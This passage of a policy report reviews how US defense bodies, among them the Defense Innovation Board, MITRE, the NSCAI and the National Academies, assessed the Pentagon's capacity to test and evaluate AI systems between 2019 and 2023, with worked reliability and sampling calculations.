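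The risk taxonomy in Recommendation 9 would allow quick adoption of mature technology for low-risk jobs and require more scrutiny elsewhere, in line with the Board's view that assurance should be proportionate to risk. It would have to classify uses rather than products, because a program that poses little risk when it sorts archive photographs poses much more if someone uses it to choose targets, which is also outside the domain testers approved it for. The Board recognized this danger and suggested that some systems might need records of who used them and why.

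None of the four recommendations has a budget or a deadline.

### MITRE's assessment

The Defense Innovation Board turned to MITRE for an assessment of the Pentagon's actual capacity, which appears in section C of the fourth appendix to the Board's supporting document. MITRE called the work high-level and the analysis preliminary. The assessment concentrates on the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Pentagon's central staff, and does not fully survey the Army, Navy and Air Force. It does not explain how MITRE gathered its information, and most of its footnotes cite public web pages, official documents and published papers.

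The assessment relies on technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that runs from basic research to equipment in use. MITRE applied the scale to the tools that testers need:

| Levels | Stage | Central work on tools for testing AI in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Basic research to proof of concept in a laboratory | Apparently no dedicated programme |
| 4–6 | Demonstration to prototype | The Test Resource Management Center had started to fund some |
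| 7–9 | Engineering to everyday use | The same center had a general investment programme, but many projects that reach level 6 have trouble getting through the acquisition system |

The table shows two gaps, and better procurement would fix only the one at the top of the scale. That gap is what Pentagon officials call the "valley of death", where a working prototype never becomes a product that a programme office can use. At the bottom, little research was under way that could lead to prototypes. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had a programme on AI that can explain its outputs but none on how to test AI.

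MITRE blamed a lack of investment by both the services and the central staff, and saw a risk that they would pay for the same tools twice. It thought standard software tools could handle much of the verification but could not validate a learned model. Most of the existing effort went to AI assistants for troops and to object classification, as in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video. Many other AI projects had few or no test tools.

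Pentagon testers also know less about a model than the people who built it, so MITRE wanted tools to help testers understand the model's behaviour. The available methods for explaining a neural network produce a simpler model that approximates it, and MITRE found that they do not give intuitive detail about what the network has learned. Testers would have to check how closely the approximation matches the network before relying on it.

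Testers were also short of data. They need ground-truth sets, which are collections of cases with known correct answers, and MITRE expected these to be hard to obtain because the Pentagon does not control the places where it fights. By the earlier arithmetic, testers need about 3,000 images without a mistake to claim fewer than one error in a thousand, and 30,000 to claim it separately for ten kinds of terrain and weather. Labelling 30,000 images would take an affordable 1,000 hours if two analysts each spent a minute on every image, but obtaining 3,000 varied images of an enemy's newest vehicle in snow may be impossible regardless of budget.

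MITRE's recommendations fall into three groups:

- *Agreements between offices.* The central offices should sign memoranda dividing up the work on test tools, so that some organisation has the mandate and money for every readiness level. They should also set up formal relationships with the services' test commands and programme offices, whose needs would guide the early research.
- *Early test science.* The central staff should fund research at levels 1 to 3 on how to validate AI, perhaps under DARPA or the Test Resource Management Center. It should also pay for ground-truth sets on real military problems and develop ways to test systems that do more than classify objects.
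- *Commercial infrastructure and practice.* The central staff should provide resources for a shared test environment, since the platform that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was building was not ready for full-scale use. It should also coordinate data standards and require new test tools to fit the commercial method of continuous integration, in which developers frequently merge, test and release small changes.

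These recommendations are more specific than the Board's own, although MITRE did not estimate what any of them would cost. MITRE's diagnosis is less independent than it looks, because it cited the Defense Science Board's 2016 study for the claim that existing test processes took little account of AI, and Butler and Finelli for the point that testing complex software becomes impractical as reliability requirements rise.

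### How far commercial practice carries over

MITRE wanted the Pentagon to reuse commercial test methods where it could, because that would make the tools cheaper to develop. But MITRE attributed the success of companies such as Netflix, Amazon, Google and Facebook to two advantages that the Pentagon lacks. These companies control their own infrastructure, from data collection to storage, while the Pentagon has old computers and several separate classified networks. The companies also release their models where mistakes do little harm.

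In live A/B testing, a company gives some customers the current version of a model and others a new one, then keeps whichever does better. This is reasonable when mistakes do little harm, but MITRE objected that doing it with troops would expose them to unnecessary risk.

The numbers support the objection. Suppose the current version of a warning system misses 10 percent of threats and the new one, unknown to anybody, misses 11 percent. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, needs about 14,750 threats in each group:

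n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.11 × 0.89) / 0.01² ≈ 14,750

A video service can collect that many clicks very quickly, and its customers lose almost nothing. Troops with the worse version would miss about 150 more threats than troops with the better one before the experiment ended.

MITRE thought the makers of self-driving cars offered a closer comparison, since their systems can also kill people. These companies were experimenting with simulation and synthetic (artificially generated) test data, although MITRE called this work nascent. Shadow testing, in which the new version runs without controlling anything, is another way to avoid experimenting on live users. The military could therefore adopt much of the commercial process for building, testing and releasing software, but not those experiments.

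### A "robust foundation" that was "not yet equipped"

In its introduction to the appendix containing MITRE's assessment, the Defense Innovation Board describes the Pentagon's existing test infrastructure as "a robust foundation" for future changes. But MITRE concludes that the current infrastructure and processes "are not yet equipped" to test AI across the department. The Board's main report leans towards the introduction's view, comparing AI's testing challenges to those of other complex systems that the Pentagon had fielded safely.

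The two statements can both be true if the foundation is institutional. The Pentagon had independent operational testers, test ranges, procedures and a long habit of testing systems before buying them, and it needed all of these for AI too. Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, later took roughly this position in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. He thought the department was "not well postured yet" to test AI, but that no one in the world was better at testing than the US military services.

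This is only a partial explanation, because both statements in the appendix are about infrastructure. An official who wanted to spend little could quote the introduction and cite Recommendation 8, which puts existing procedures before new infrastructure. MITRE's statement deserves more weight because it identified a missing research programme, scarce data and an unfinished platform, all of which officials could check, while the introduction relied mainly on the department's long history of testing. MITRE does research for the government and so had some interest in larger research budgets, but its claim that the programme was missing would have been easy to disprove if it were false.

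### What became of the 2020 testing paper?

After adopting the principles, the Pentagon asked the Board to develop suitable requirements for testing AI, according to GovernmentCIO Media's *Defense Board Remote Work Recommendations Can Bolster IT Workforce*. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) for March list the project as upcoming work. A meeting planned for June was postponed to 15 September, and Doubleday (2020), in *Defense Innovation Board to discuss autonomous systems, software in rescheduled meeting*, reported that members would vote there on a recommendation about testing autonomous systems.

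The resolution put to the meeting called for the Pentagon to develop its own test methods as soon as possible rather than wait for others to supply them. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Adopts AI Testing, Digital Workforce Recruitment Resolutions* (2020) starts its account of the resolution from the premise that no proven methods existed for testing nondeterministic AI. The resolution also warned that without more education and a wider range of test programmes, the department would struggle even to assess its current processes.

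The premise depends on what "nondeterministic" means. Strictly, a nondeterministic system can give different outputs for the same input. Testers can handle that by repeating trials, and the earlier figure of 2,995 runs without a failure still applies if the chance of failure stays constant. Most frozen recognisers are not nondeterministic in this sense. Nextgov, however, used the word for systems that are "less predictable, more adaptable". The premise is much stronger for those systems, because their chance of failure may change while testers are measuring it.

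In the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) for September, Danny Hillis, a computer designer on the Board, divides the problem more usefully, by whether the uncertainty is in a system's function, its inputs or its outputs. Hypothetically, nobody can write down the rule that a neural network follows (function), a drone may fly into weather that no one planned for (input), and two experienced officers may disagree about which supply plan is best (output). Better tools for inspecting models would help with the network but not with the drone. The problem of defining a domain of use came up again when Richard Murray, an engineering professor, added that a fighter aircraft has physical limits, while the boundaries of a cyber system are much harder to understand.

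Accounts differ on whether the Defense Innovation Board adopted anything about testing that day. Nextgov reported that it adopted the resolution, but the Board's minutes record only one vote, on a report about remote work. GovernmentCIO Media described the testing material as "initial thoughts". At most, the Board seems to have approved a statement of the problem and a promise to continue. Its subcommittee hoped to finish two reports by December 2020, one with background and one with recommendations.

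Neither report appears to have been published. *Defense Innovation Board Products*, a list kept by the Board's successor, the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, has no entries for 2019 through 2024. That is weak evidence by itself, because the list also omits the 2019 principles. But the Board's later work was on other subjects, which also suggests that the reports were not published. Its two new studies in early 2023 were about science strategy and investment capital (Department of Defense, 2023), and the newest reports it presented in January 2025 were about producing unmanned weapons at scale and nontraditional innovation.

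Upheaval at the Board probably contributed to its failure to finish the recommendations. Four members, including Eric Schmidt, the chair until that year, ended their terms around the September meeting. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then dismissed several hundred members of the Pentagon's advisory boards, effective 16 February 2021, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported almost a year later that the Defense Innovation Board's status was still unresolved. The dismissals may explain why nobody finished the recommendations afterwards, but they came too late to explain why the Board missed its December date.

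## What did the National Security Commission on AI recommend in 2021?

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the Defense Innovation Board until 2020, also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In July 2020, the Commission made three recommendations about testing in its *Second Quarter Recommendations*, a memo to Congress and the executive branch. The Board was then still working on its own testing recommendations, which it apparently never published.

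The Commission's main complaint was that the Pentagon traditionally tested systems near the end of development, whereas AI developers build, test and revise in short cycles. The Commission also thought it was hard to vouch for an AI system in an unfamiliar environment, so testers should validate each use separately and recertify the system regularly. The service laboratories struggled to keep test equipment running because they were funded project by project.

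The three proposals fed into Chapter 7 of the final report, which the Commission delivered on 1 March 2021:

| Proposal in July 2020 | Who should act, and by when | Closest measure in March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A framework for testing AI | A lead entity with resources from the Secretary of Defense, within six months of being given the task | A framework and culture of continuous testing; new processes for setting requirements |
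| Common tools for building testbeds | A lead entity with resources from the Secretary; no deadline | Wider access to tools; new or updated test ranges |
| Testbeds at research centres for commercial products | The Pentagon, which would pay for them; no deadline or sum | None among the chapter's four measures for the Pentagon |

### The plan of July 2020

The framework was the most detailed of the three. The Commission listed eight things it should do, among them setting quality standards for training and test data, providing metrics for robustness and resistance to attack, and defining when a new use calls for another evaluation. Testing would start "on the inside" and work outward. For a hypothetical recogniser that finds vehicles in drone video, this could mean:

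1. Testers run the model by itself on labelled images that it has never processed.
2. They install it in the drone and check that it still works with the real camera, processor and data link.
3. They pass its alerts to analysts and measure what the analysts do with them.
4. They put the drone and its operators into an exercise, along with any other AI systems that use its output.

If a fault appears in the exercise, the developers change the model and the cycle starts again.

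The framework would also give officials a process for writing requirements that testers can check. For example, "reliably detects enemy vehicles" is too vague to test, but testers can check whether a system "finds 90 percent of uncovered armoured vehicles in daylight, with at most one false alarm per ten square kilometres". Users can also see that this more specific requirement doesn't cover performance at night or against camouflage.

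For the second proposal, the Commission listed the tools that a testbed needs, including simulation services, instruments that show what an AI component is doing, artificially generated data, and digital twins, which are detailed computer copies of particular systems. It said units in the field should also have reduced versions of some of these tools. The Commission conceded that much of the testing workforce did not yet have the expertise to build all this, and wanted the Pentagon's leadership to bring the experts together.

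Under the third proposal, research centres would pick representative military tasks, test commercial and academic products on them, and report what the market could not supply. NSCAI preferred such centres partly because they have no profit motive. This precaution was sensible because the commission's members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Andrew Jassy of Amazon and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whose companies sell computing and AI to governments.

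The centre also has to allow for luck when it compares products. Suppose twenty companies submit recognisers that are all 90 percent accurate, and the centre tests each one on its own random set of 1,000 images. The best score will be about 91.8 percent by chance, and the centre would need fresh images to measure the winner's true accuracy.

### Frozen models and living software

The Commission did not expect the Pentagon to let individual systems learn on their own in the field when safety was at stake. It took Tesla's approach as its model. Tesla collects data from customers' cars, updates its software in a controlled setting, and sends the new version to the fleet only after testing it, so a version does not change once it is in the cars.

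The military can't learn as much from everyday use as Tesla can. Tesla's customers drive in ordinary traffic every day, but a weapon may not encounter the enemy it was built for until a war starts, so peacetime data would provide little information about how it performs against that enemy.

Two footnotes later, NSCAI described AI systems as typically nondeterministic and "dynamically changing over the course of their operation", and called for testbeds that can evaluate "continuously living software". This is hard to reconcile with the Tesla model. Software that changes while it runs needs test methods that the Commission described as an area of research, and the memo has no separate plans for such software and the Tesla model.

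### Money for testbeds

The memo's most specific financial advice concerned money that the directors of defense laboratories can spend on projects of their own choosing. Under the defense authorisation act for fiscal year 2009, directors could use between 2 and 4 percent of their laboratories' funds, or of what they charged customers, but could spend no more than $6 million on a single infrastructure project. NSCAI asked Congress to raise that cap so that laboratories could buy equipment and build testbeds, and suggested making the full 4 percent compulsory. It also wanted the Pentagon's Comptroller to let laboratories save the money from one year to the next.

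The Navy's laboratories were charging customers 2 percent. At that rate, a laboratory needs $300 million of customers' work to collect $6 million. At 4 percent, it needs $150 million. The same fund also has to cover research, training and repairs, so laboratories would build testbeds slowly even at the higher rate.

The Commission also supported a trial of a single budget category for software, an idea from the Defense Innovation Board's 2019 software study. Pentagon programmes normally pay for development, purchase and upkeep from separate accounts, each with its own spending rules. This makes it awkward to test, fix and release software continuously, and testing throughout a system's life is difficult to sustain if the money for it runs out when development officially ends. Nine programmes were due to try the new category in fiscal year 2021, and the Commission wanted to add an early research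 effort in 2022.

NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) returned briefly to testing that autumn. It proposed national testbeds for universities and companies, and a shared digital system for the national security agencies that would connect researchers to data, trained models, computing and test ranges. It left the details of that system for the final report.

### What "justified confidence" means

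Chapter 7 starts from the rule that agencies should develop and field AI only with justified confidence. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, the Commission's summary of the chapter, traces the term to ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-1, an international standard on software and systems engineering. The standard defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence" and states that the more people depend on a system, the stronger those grounds need to be.

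The more often a unit will use a system, the more trials testers need. If the unit will use it N times and wants to expect less than one failure in total, the failure rate must be below 1/N. By the earlier formula, testers need about 3N representative trials without a failure to show this at 95 percent confidence. That means about 300 trials for 100 uses and 30,000 for 10,000 uses. If a single failure could kill people, even one expected failure is too many, and testers need still more trials.

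The Commission defended the rule on practical grounds. It argued that AI systems which often fail or behave unpredictably will be rejected by the leaders and operators they are meant for, and will lose both their funding from Congress and the backing of the public. The Defense Innovation Board had treated good engineering as an ethical duty, while the Commission presented it here as a condition of getting AI into service. This argument alone calls only for confidence, which a test that overstated a system's performance would also provide until the system failed. The requirement that confidence be justified rules out such tests.

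The Commission left it to whoever uses the system to decide "how much confidence in the machine is enough confidence". No single number would suit both a spare-parts planner and a missile defence system, but the Commission gave no method for setting one. Two commanders could therefore look at the same test results, reach opposite decisions, and both claim to have followed the Commission.

The National Academies later used the same term in the title of *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), the proceedings of a September 2022 workshop for their Army research board.

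### The case for a new kind of testing

According to NSCAI, AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and those limits are hard to know in advance. Either problem alone would be manageable. If engineers knew that a recogniser failed below a certain light level, commanders could stop using it at dusk. If performance declined gradually, operators would have some warning before the system became useless. But when a system fails suddenly at an unknown limit, a good average score offers little help in deciding when to stop using it. The Commission acknowledged that other software and people also have limits, but thought there was less science to explain why, when and how AI fails.

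The Commission argued that the way older systems are tested cannot provide enough assurance that AI will work as intended, particularly when it interacts with people and other systems. It concluded that agencies therefore lacked common metrics of trustworthiness. The National Academies later quoted the passage on testing in their study for the Air Force.

Without common metrics, a better product can look worse than its competitor. Suppose a company tests its recogniser on 100,000 small image tiles, of which 1,000 contain a vehicle. It finds 950 of them and advertises a detection rate of 95 percent. If it also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the 99,000 empty tiles, it produces 990 false alarms, and more than half of its alerts are wrong. A competitor that reports the share of its alerts that are correct would look much worse, even if its product were better. Agreeing on which figures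 to report would fix this problem without any new science, but it would not reveal the unknown limits of what a system can do, which are much harder to find.

The Commission concluded from this that the government needs "an entirely new type of TEVV", but its reasons support a more modest change. Labelled test sets, simulation, integration tests and automatic checks on every release already existed, and the 2020 memo relied on them heavily. The government was not in the habit of using them from the start of development to the end of service, and it still needed research on the questions that no existing method could answer.

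### Four measures for the Pentagon

The first measure NSCAI recommended to the Pentagon was a framework and a culture of continuous testing. The Commission had reason to include culture. In the 2020 memo, it had found that most Pentagon offices were slow to accept each other's security approvals for software, even though policy already encouraged them to do so. Offices could easily be as slow to follow a new testing policy.

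Second, the Commission wanted tools for TEVV to be available across the department, which would spare each programme from building its own.

The third measure was to update or create live, virtual and constructive ranges for AI. In a live test, real people operate real equipment. In a virtual test, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a cockpit simulator. In a constructive test, a computer simulates both the equipment and the people. Testers can also combine the three. For instance, a real drone might fly over an empty field while a computer inserts a simulated tank column into its video and a simulated commander orders the column to scatter. This gives testers far more enemy vehicles than any range could afford to provide.

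The Commission expected physical ranges to need better digital infrastructure, including digital twins. Simulated scenes carry an extra risk when the system being tested uses AI. A simulated tank that looks real to a pilot may have slightly wrong textures or shadows, and an image-recognition system may respond to those instead of the tank's shape. Testers would have to compare the simulated results with some live trials before trusting them, as the Defense Science Board had recommended in 2016.

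Fourth, the Pentagon should restructure the processes behind its requirements for design, development and testing. The 2020 memo had included testable requirements as one item in the framework. Making them a separate recommendation was an improvement, because testers can do little about a vague requirement they receive years after it was written.

### A task for the standards institute

The Commission recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, supply common metrics. It wanted the agency to work with experts and users from industry, universities and government to provide, and regularly update, standards, performance metrics and tools for assessing confidence in models, data, training environments and predicted results.

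A civilian institute was a reasonable choice to set metrics that many agencies and companies would share. It could define what counts as a false alarm and how to report uncertainty. But it has no authority over the Pentagon's testers, and it would not normally know how an enemy's newest jammer affects a sensor. The Pentagon would still have to set its own thresholds and build its own test cases.

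### People, machines and monitoring in use

NSCAI also recommended that national security laboratories run a long-term programme on how people and AI work together, including better ways to measure their joint performance. People may trust a machine too much or too little, and they need enough information to intervene, but not more than they can absorb.

Testing a machine alone can be misleading when a person can overrule it. A recogniser might classify 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and an analyst might correct half of its 100 errors but wrongly overrule 8 percent of its correct answers. Together they would get 900 + 50 − 72 = 878 right, fewer than the machine alone. If better training for the analyst or a clearer display cut the wrongful overruling to 2 percent, they would get 932 right with the same model. The Commission's emphasis on repeated experiments with real users follows from this,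 as does its view that agencies need to decide what standard a machine should meet compared with a person.

The Commission wanted agencies to monitor fielded AI systems as they run, and to build in the instruments for doing so. It also suggested designs in which AI components check the data they receive and pass on. A recogniser might reject a frame taken with the lens covered, or flag a "tank" that appears to be moving at 300 kilometres an hour. Because these checks catch only implausible results, they will miss a civilian lorry that the model confidently labels as a missile launcher. Somebody still has to find out what was really there and record it.

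According to the Commission, agencies and oversight bodies had trouble seeing what their systems were doing, while vendors wanted to know what monitoring instruments they should provide. Clearer contracts could solve part of that problem. The Commission also warned that monitoring equipment can give spies or saboteurs a way into those systems.

The Commission also covered documentation as a safeguard, in an appendix on responsible development. NSCAI's *Key Considerations* explains that the appendix first accompanied the July 2020 memo and that its ideas were important in shaping Chapter 7. The appendix said developers should record the data and methods they used to train and test a model, and the conditions under which a new use requires retesting or retraining. The Commission also suggested exploring labels that state the narrow task for which a system was designed and tested, because a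 soldier might otherwise know only that the system had passed its tests.

### How much did the Commission leave open?

The Commission announced a new type of testing, but the chapter's summary largely leaves out what it would consist of. The four measures name a framework, tools, ranges and processes, and assign them to the Pentagon as a whole, without the lead entity or six-month deadline of 2020. NSCAI's *The Final Report* also has a Blueprint for Action for Chapter 7, one of a series that sets out more detailed steps for the government, and its appendices include draft legislation and a table of recommended funding.

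The 2020 memo also partly answers the critic, because a competent office could have started work from it. It gives an order for testing, lists tools, names an official who should appoint someone to lead, and explains why laboratories could not maintain testbeds.

The Commission asked for a framework that would "provide testing methodologies and metrics" for trustworthiness and robustness, but did not supply any itself. It wanted the framework finished in six months, while acknowledging that many of the methods still needed significant research. In that time, an office could have collected existing methods and agreed on how to report results, but it could not have worked out how to identify the unknown conditions under which a model fails. The framework would therefore have had gaps, though it would still have been useful if they were marked.

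### Ready by 2025

Elsewhere in the final report, the Commission urged speed. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* concludes that the United States "must act now to field AI systems". NSCAI's *Foundations of Future Defense*, the summary of Chapter 2, sets 2025 as the date by which the Pentagon should have the foundations for using AI widely. All new programmes would follow the design of a common digital system, and existing ones would become compatible with it where possible. The Commission also wanted the Pentagon to spend at least $8 billion a year on AI research and development, up from roughly $1.5 billion, although it warned of large margins of error in the spending data. The summary does not set aside a share of this money for testing.

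The 2025 goal is compatible with careful testing, at least on paper. The foundations consist of training, business practices and infrastructure, which includes ready-made environments for testing AI, so a department that met the goal would have been better equipped to test.

The introduction to NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (2021), released that January, summed up the Commission's attitude to speed with a motto from the basketball coach John Wooden, "be quick, but don't hurry". It said that all AI systems needed rigorous testing and that a rushed failure could lead to a loss of public support. It also warned that, if the military delayed, American troops might have to use outdated equipment against a modern enemy.

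That second consideration can justify requiring less evidence. Suppose an existing warning system misses 20 percent of threats, and a new one misses 30 out of 300 in a representative test. The new system's true miss rate is very probably below 14 percent. Testers cannot guarantee that it is safe, but they have good evidence that troops would be better off with it. The argument fails if the new system introduces a new danger, such as firing on friendly aircraft, because a comparison of missed threats would not reveal it.

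The schedule was harder to defend. Even if "by 2025" meant the end of that year, the Pentagon had less than five years to build the common system, train its people and develop testing methods that the Commission considered a research problem. With enough money, it could build the system and train people on a timetable, but the research might not keep to one. The Commission did not say which uses of AI should wait if the testing methods were not ready in time.

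## What did the National Academies find in the Air Force in 2023?

The Department of the Air Force, which runs both the Air Force and the Space Force, asked a narrower question than the Commission had. It wanted to know whether the Air Force Test Center could test AI-enabled systems rigorously and objectively, in operational conditions and against realistic threats. A committee of outside experts spent more than a year on the answer, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The department had set three tasks:

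- Compare the Air Force's testing methods with those of commercial industry.
- Consider examples of "AI corruption" in operational conditions and under cyberattack.
- Recommend research that could help to detect and limit such corruption.

The committee decided it could not separate these tasks from how the Air Force writes requirements, buys software and trains people, so most of its recommendations go well beyond the test centre.

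The committee heard from officials, companies and academics, and visited Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where the Air Force was setting up a proving ground for AI. One of its two chairs, May Casterline, worked for NVIDIA, whose chips many developers use to train AI. Much of the material on commercial practice also came from NVIDIA, and the committee recommended large investments in AI computing. NVIDIA's involvement is a reason to treat the comparison with industry cautiously, but it matters less for the findings about the Air Force's own gaps, which came largely from Air Force officials.

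The committee relied mostly on testimony because there was little other evidence to collect. Congress's auditors had counted 80 Air Force projects using AI in April 2021, 74 funded with research money and six with procurement money. The committee knew of no major programme that had yet bought modern AI through the standard process, though it had no knowledge of classified work. The Defense Science Board had faced a similar lack of formal test records in 2012.

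### What flight testing had and AI testing lacked

The Test Center dates from 1951. One of its wings, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, flies about 90 aircraft on more than 7,400 missions a year, including over 1,900 test missions. According to the National Academies, aircrews initially trust a new aircraft because they know the testers' record. They also get explicit warnings about the aircraft's limits and use simulators to practise responding to failures.

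The committee attributed this success to a large trained workforce, sustained funding, dedicated organisations and ranges, and education throughout a tester's career. (Its summary also calls earlier testing "notoriously under-resourced", so the old system was perhaps not as comfortable as the comparison suggests.) It found much less in place for AI:

| Finding | What the committee found |
|---|---|
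| 2-1 | The Air Force had no standard way to measure how well people and AI systems work together |
| 3-2 | It had no standard, repeatable process for integrating, testing, buying, developing and sustaining AI |
| 3-3 | The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation had not published department-wide guidance on testing AI |
| 3-4 | Developmental and operational testing had no clear boundary for AI |
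| 3-5 | The Air Force's AI work had concentrated on images and language, and had not extended to testing whole systems |
| 4-1 | Nobody below the Secretary of the Air Force and the two service chiefs had the authority to make the necessary changes |

Each project therefore invented its own tests. The committee thought many of these followed sound commercial practice, but the next project had no common method to rely on. An official from the Director's office said the Pentagon was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning, and that his office's established test designs were not sufficient for it. The committee advised the Air Force to use the playbooks of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, the successor to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, until formal guidance arrived.

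The problem in Finding 3-4 comes as much from the nature of AI as from policy. Developers keep retraining AI models, so engineering checks and realistic trials have to be repeated, and officials had given testers little direction on how to organise this. The Defense Science Board had criticised the separation between these two kinds of testing in 2016 without working out an alternative. The committee pointed to an alternative at Eglin, a combined test force for aircraft software. Developmental and operational testers take turns to command it, and the commander can direct resources from both sides. This arrangement deals with coordination but does not settle who should give the independent final verdict.

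In its strongest argument, the committee assumed that an AI system had good data and reasonable requirements, and that both groups of testers had the equipment they needed. The testers certify the system and hand it to an operational unit. Somebody then has to monitor the model, retrain it when conditions change and certify it again. Better testing before fielding would not solve this problem, because these units have no staff, equipment or instructions for that work.

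### Data, people and authority

The National Academies found that the Air Force collected huge amounts of data but seldom stored or tracked them in a form that AI developers and testers could easily use. The Air Force also lacked the computing power, simulations and digital twins needed to develop and test advanced AI. Eglin charges its customers for tests, and its commanders said this is too slow when an urgent AI test needs money immediately.

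Nobody knew how many people in the Air Force understood AI or how many knew how to test it. The committee proposed a survey modelled on an earlier Air Force programme in which staff assessed their own programming skills. It expected that the Air Force could not build a workforce fast enough to meet demand over the next five years, so it wanted to move existing experts into testing. It also wanted testers to spend time in operational units, as test pilots already do.

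In 2022, the Air Force gave the commander of the 96th Operations Group at Eglin the additional job of chief of AI test and operations, and the Test Center published a strategy for modernising its digital equipment. The committee welcomed both steps but concluded that the commander lacked the authority to change practice across the department. It wanted a general or senior civilian to act as "champion", with power delegated by the Secretary.

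The committee cited the precedent of an earlier National Academies study on experimentation, which had recommended putting one person in charge. The Air Force gave the job to General Ellen Pawlikowski, and the committee called the result a great success. However, the Air Force chief of staff had chartered the new organisations before that study ended. The precedent suggests that a champion can be effective when the service's leaders already want the change, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when they have other priorities.

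### Which recommendations came first?

The committee ranked only the recommendations in its fourth chapter by urgency. It added that its time frames were not "hard delineations".

| No. | Addressee | What the addressee should do | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-1 | Secretary of the Air Force and service chiefs | Appoint a champion for AI testing with authority and resources | Immediately |
| 4-4 | Department of the Air Force | Establish AI red teams, test against the threats they find, and invest accordingly | Teams immediately; coordinated investment after more than 5 years |
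| 4-6 | Department and its AI champion | Build a culture of AI testing; educate staff; put core training under the Test Center | Core training immediately; wider education in 3–5 years; culture after more than 5 |
| 4-2 | Department of the Air Force | Buy AI more flexibly and develop it in short cycles | 3–5 years |
| 4-3 | Department of the Air Force | Build AI into main programmes and their test plans where practical | 3–5 years |
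| 4-5 | Department of the Air Force | Update the data strategy; invest in computing, storage and simulators | 3–5 years |
| 4-7 | Department of the Air Force | Measure current skills, train in tiers and move experts into testing | 3–5 years |
| 2-1 | Department leadership | Develop measures of how people and AI perform together | Not ranked |
| 3-1 | AI testing champion | List the infrastructure needed to train models, and work with suppliers to adapt their products | Not ranked |
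| 3-2 | Department leadership | Make testing continuous from design to the end of service | Not ranked |
| 3-3 | Department of the Air Force | Use a forthcoming international report on AI and functional safety as a starting point | Not ranked |
| 3-4 | Department, with the Chief Digital and AI Office | Adopt a definition of AI assurance | Not ranked |
| 3-5 | Department of the Air Force | Develop standard tests for the main risks of AI | Not ranked |

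Most of these recommendations are addressed to an entire department, as the Defense Science Board's had been to the "test and evaluation community" in 2016. This time, though, the committee saw the problem and made appointing a responsible person its first step. The rest of the plan depends on that appointment, which is a weakness. Recommendation 3-1, for instance, is addressed to a champion who had not yet been appointed.

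The schedule for red teams is also odd, because the Air Force would set them up immediately but might wait more than five years to coordinate its investments with their findings. If a team discovered in its first year how to hide tanks from a recognition system, the fix would need funding long before the five years were up.

### A weather radar where there is no radar

The committee's fullest example from the Air Force is the Global Synthetic Weather Radar. It combines lightning data, satellite images and numerical weather models to produce a radar-like picture of storms in the large parts of the world that have no weather radars.

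Two organisations did the testing that the National Academies described:

1. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a government-funded research centre, adapted a model it had built for civil aviation. It tested the prototype extensively on global weather data, and had to tune and retrain it for different regions.
2. The laboratory put a working version on a government cloud service, where the contractor, NextGen Federal Systems, could examine and refine it.
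3. The contractor installed its own copy and checked it against the laboratory's prototype.
4. The two organisations fixed faults that automatic scanners had found in the code, and wrote tests for individual parts and for the parts working together.
5. The contractor also received the datasets and training process, so that it could reproduce the laboratory's results.

The third step, verification, can show that the contractor copied the prototype correctly, but if the prototype draws a storm in the wrong place, a perfect copy will too. To validate the system, testers have to compare its pictures with real weather, which is hardest in the places where the Air Force needs it. They could withhold a Kansas radar's readings from the model and check whether it reproduces them. A good result would be encouraging, but storms over the Sahara may look different in satellite data, and there may be no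 radar there to check against.

The committee got this account from the laboratory, and it includes no accuracy figures and no test by the Air Force's independent operational testers. The project is good evidence that a developer can hand over a model with the data and tests needed to maintain it, but it is little evidence of how well the Air Force itself could judge such a model.

Project Maven, a Pentagon project outside the Air Force, was a better example of independent testing. Its staff tested vendors' image-recognition models on data the vendors had never received. In 2019 or 2020, an update to a fielded model scored worse than the version it was meant to replace. Users needed the update urgently, but the team delayed it rather than assume the test was wrong. The team eventually learned that the vendor had lost several key data scientists and that their replacements had not tested the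 model enough. Jack Shanahan, a committee member, had led Maven, so this is partly an insider's account of a success. But the example is specific, and it shows why testers should not rely on a vendor's own results.

### What the Air Force could take from industry

Like MITRE in 2019, the committee used self-driving cars as its main comparison. Their makers use data from cars on the road to improve each new version, the same cycle the Commission had described at Tesla. To avoid storing everything, some cars record mainly the moments when the AI and the human driver disagree. The National Academies listed four ways to test new versions: replaying recorded sensor data, replaying recordings with artificial objects added, full simulation, and driving on tracks or public roads.

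An aircraft can only join such a cycle if it can record what its sensors detected and what the model did, and send the data back in a usable form. Designers have to include this in the aircraft's requirements years before testers get involved. Commercial systems tend to rely on a constant, fast connection to a data centre, which a squadron near the front may not have. The committee therefore expected some units to retrain and retest models themselves, with the right equipment and staff, and send the new versions back to a central system later. This carries the danger of hurried retraining in the field, which the Defense Innovation Board had raised in 2019.

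NVIDIA told the committee that AI components will always have some way of failing, and that no formal method can prove them correct. One response is to use two components. If each fails in a fraction 10⁻ⁿ of cases and their failures are independent, both will fail together in:

10⁻ⁿ × 10⁻ⁿ = 10⁻²ⁿ

Two neural networks may share a weakness, which makes them more likely to fail together. Suppose each fails once in 1,000 cases, and one in twenty of the first network's failures is also a failure of the second. They then fail together about once in 20,000 cases, fifty times as often as the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. NVIDIA's design instead pairs a neural network with software that follows written rules, and a third program, the arbiter, decides between them.

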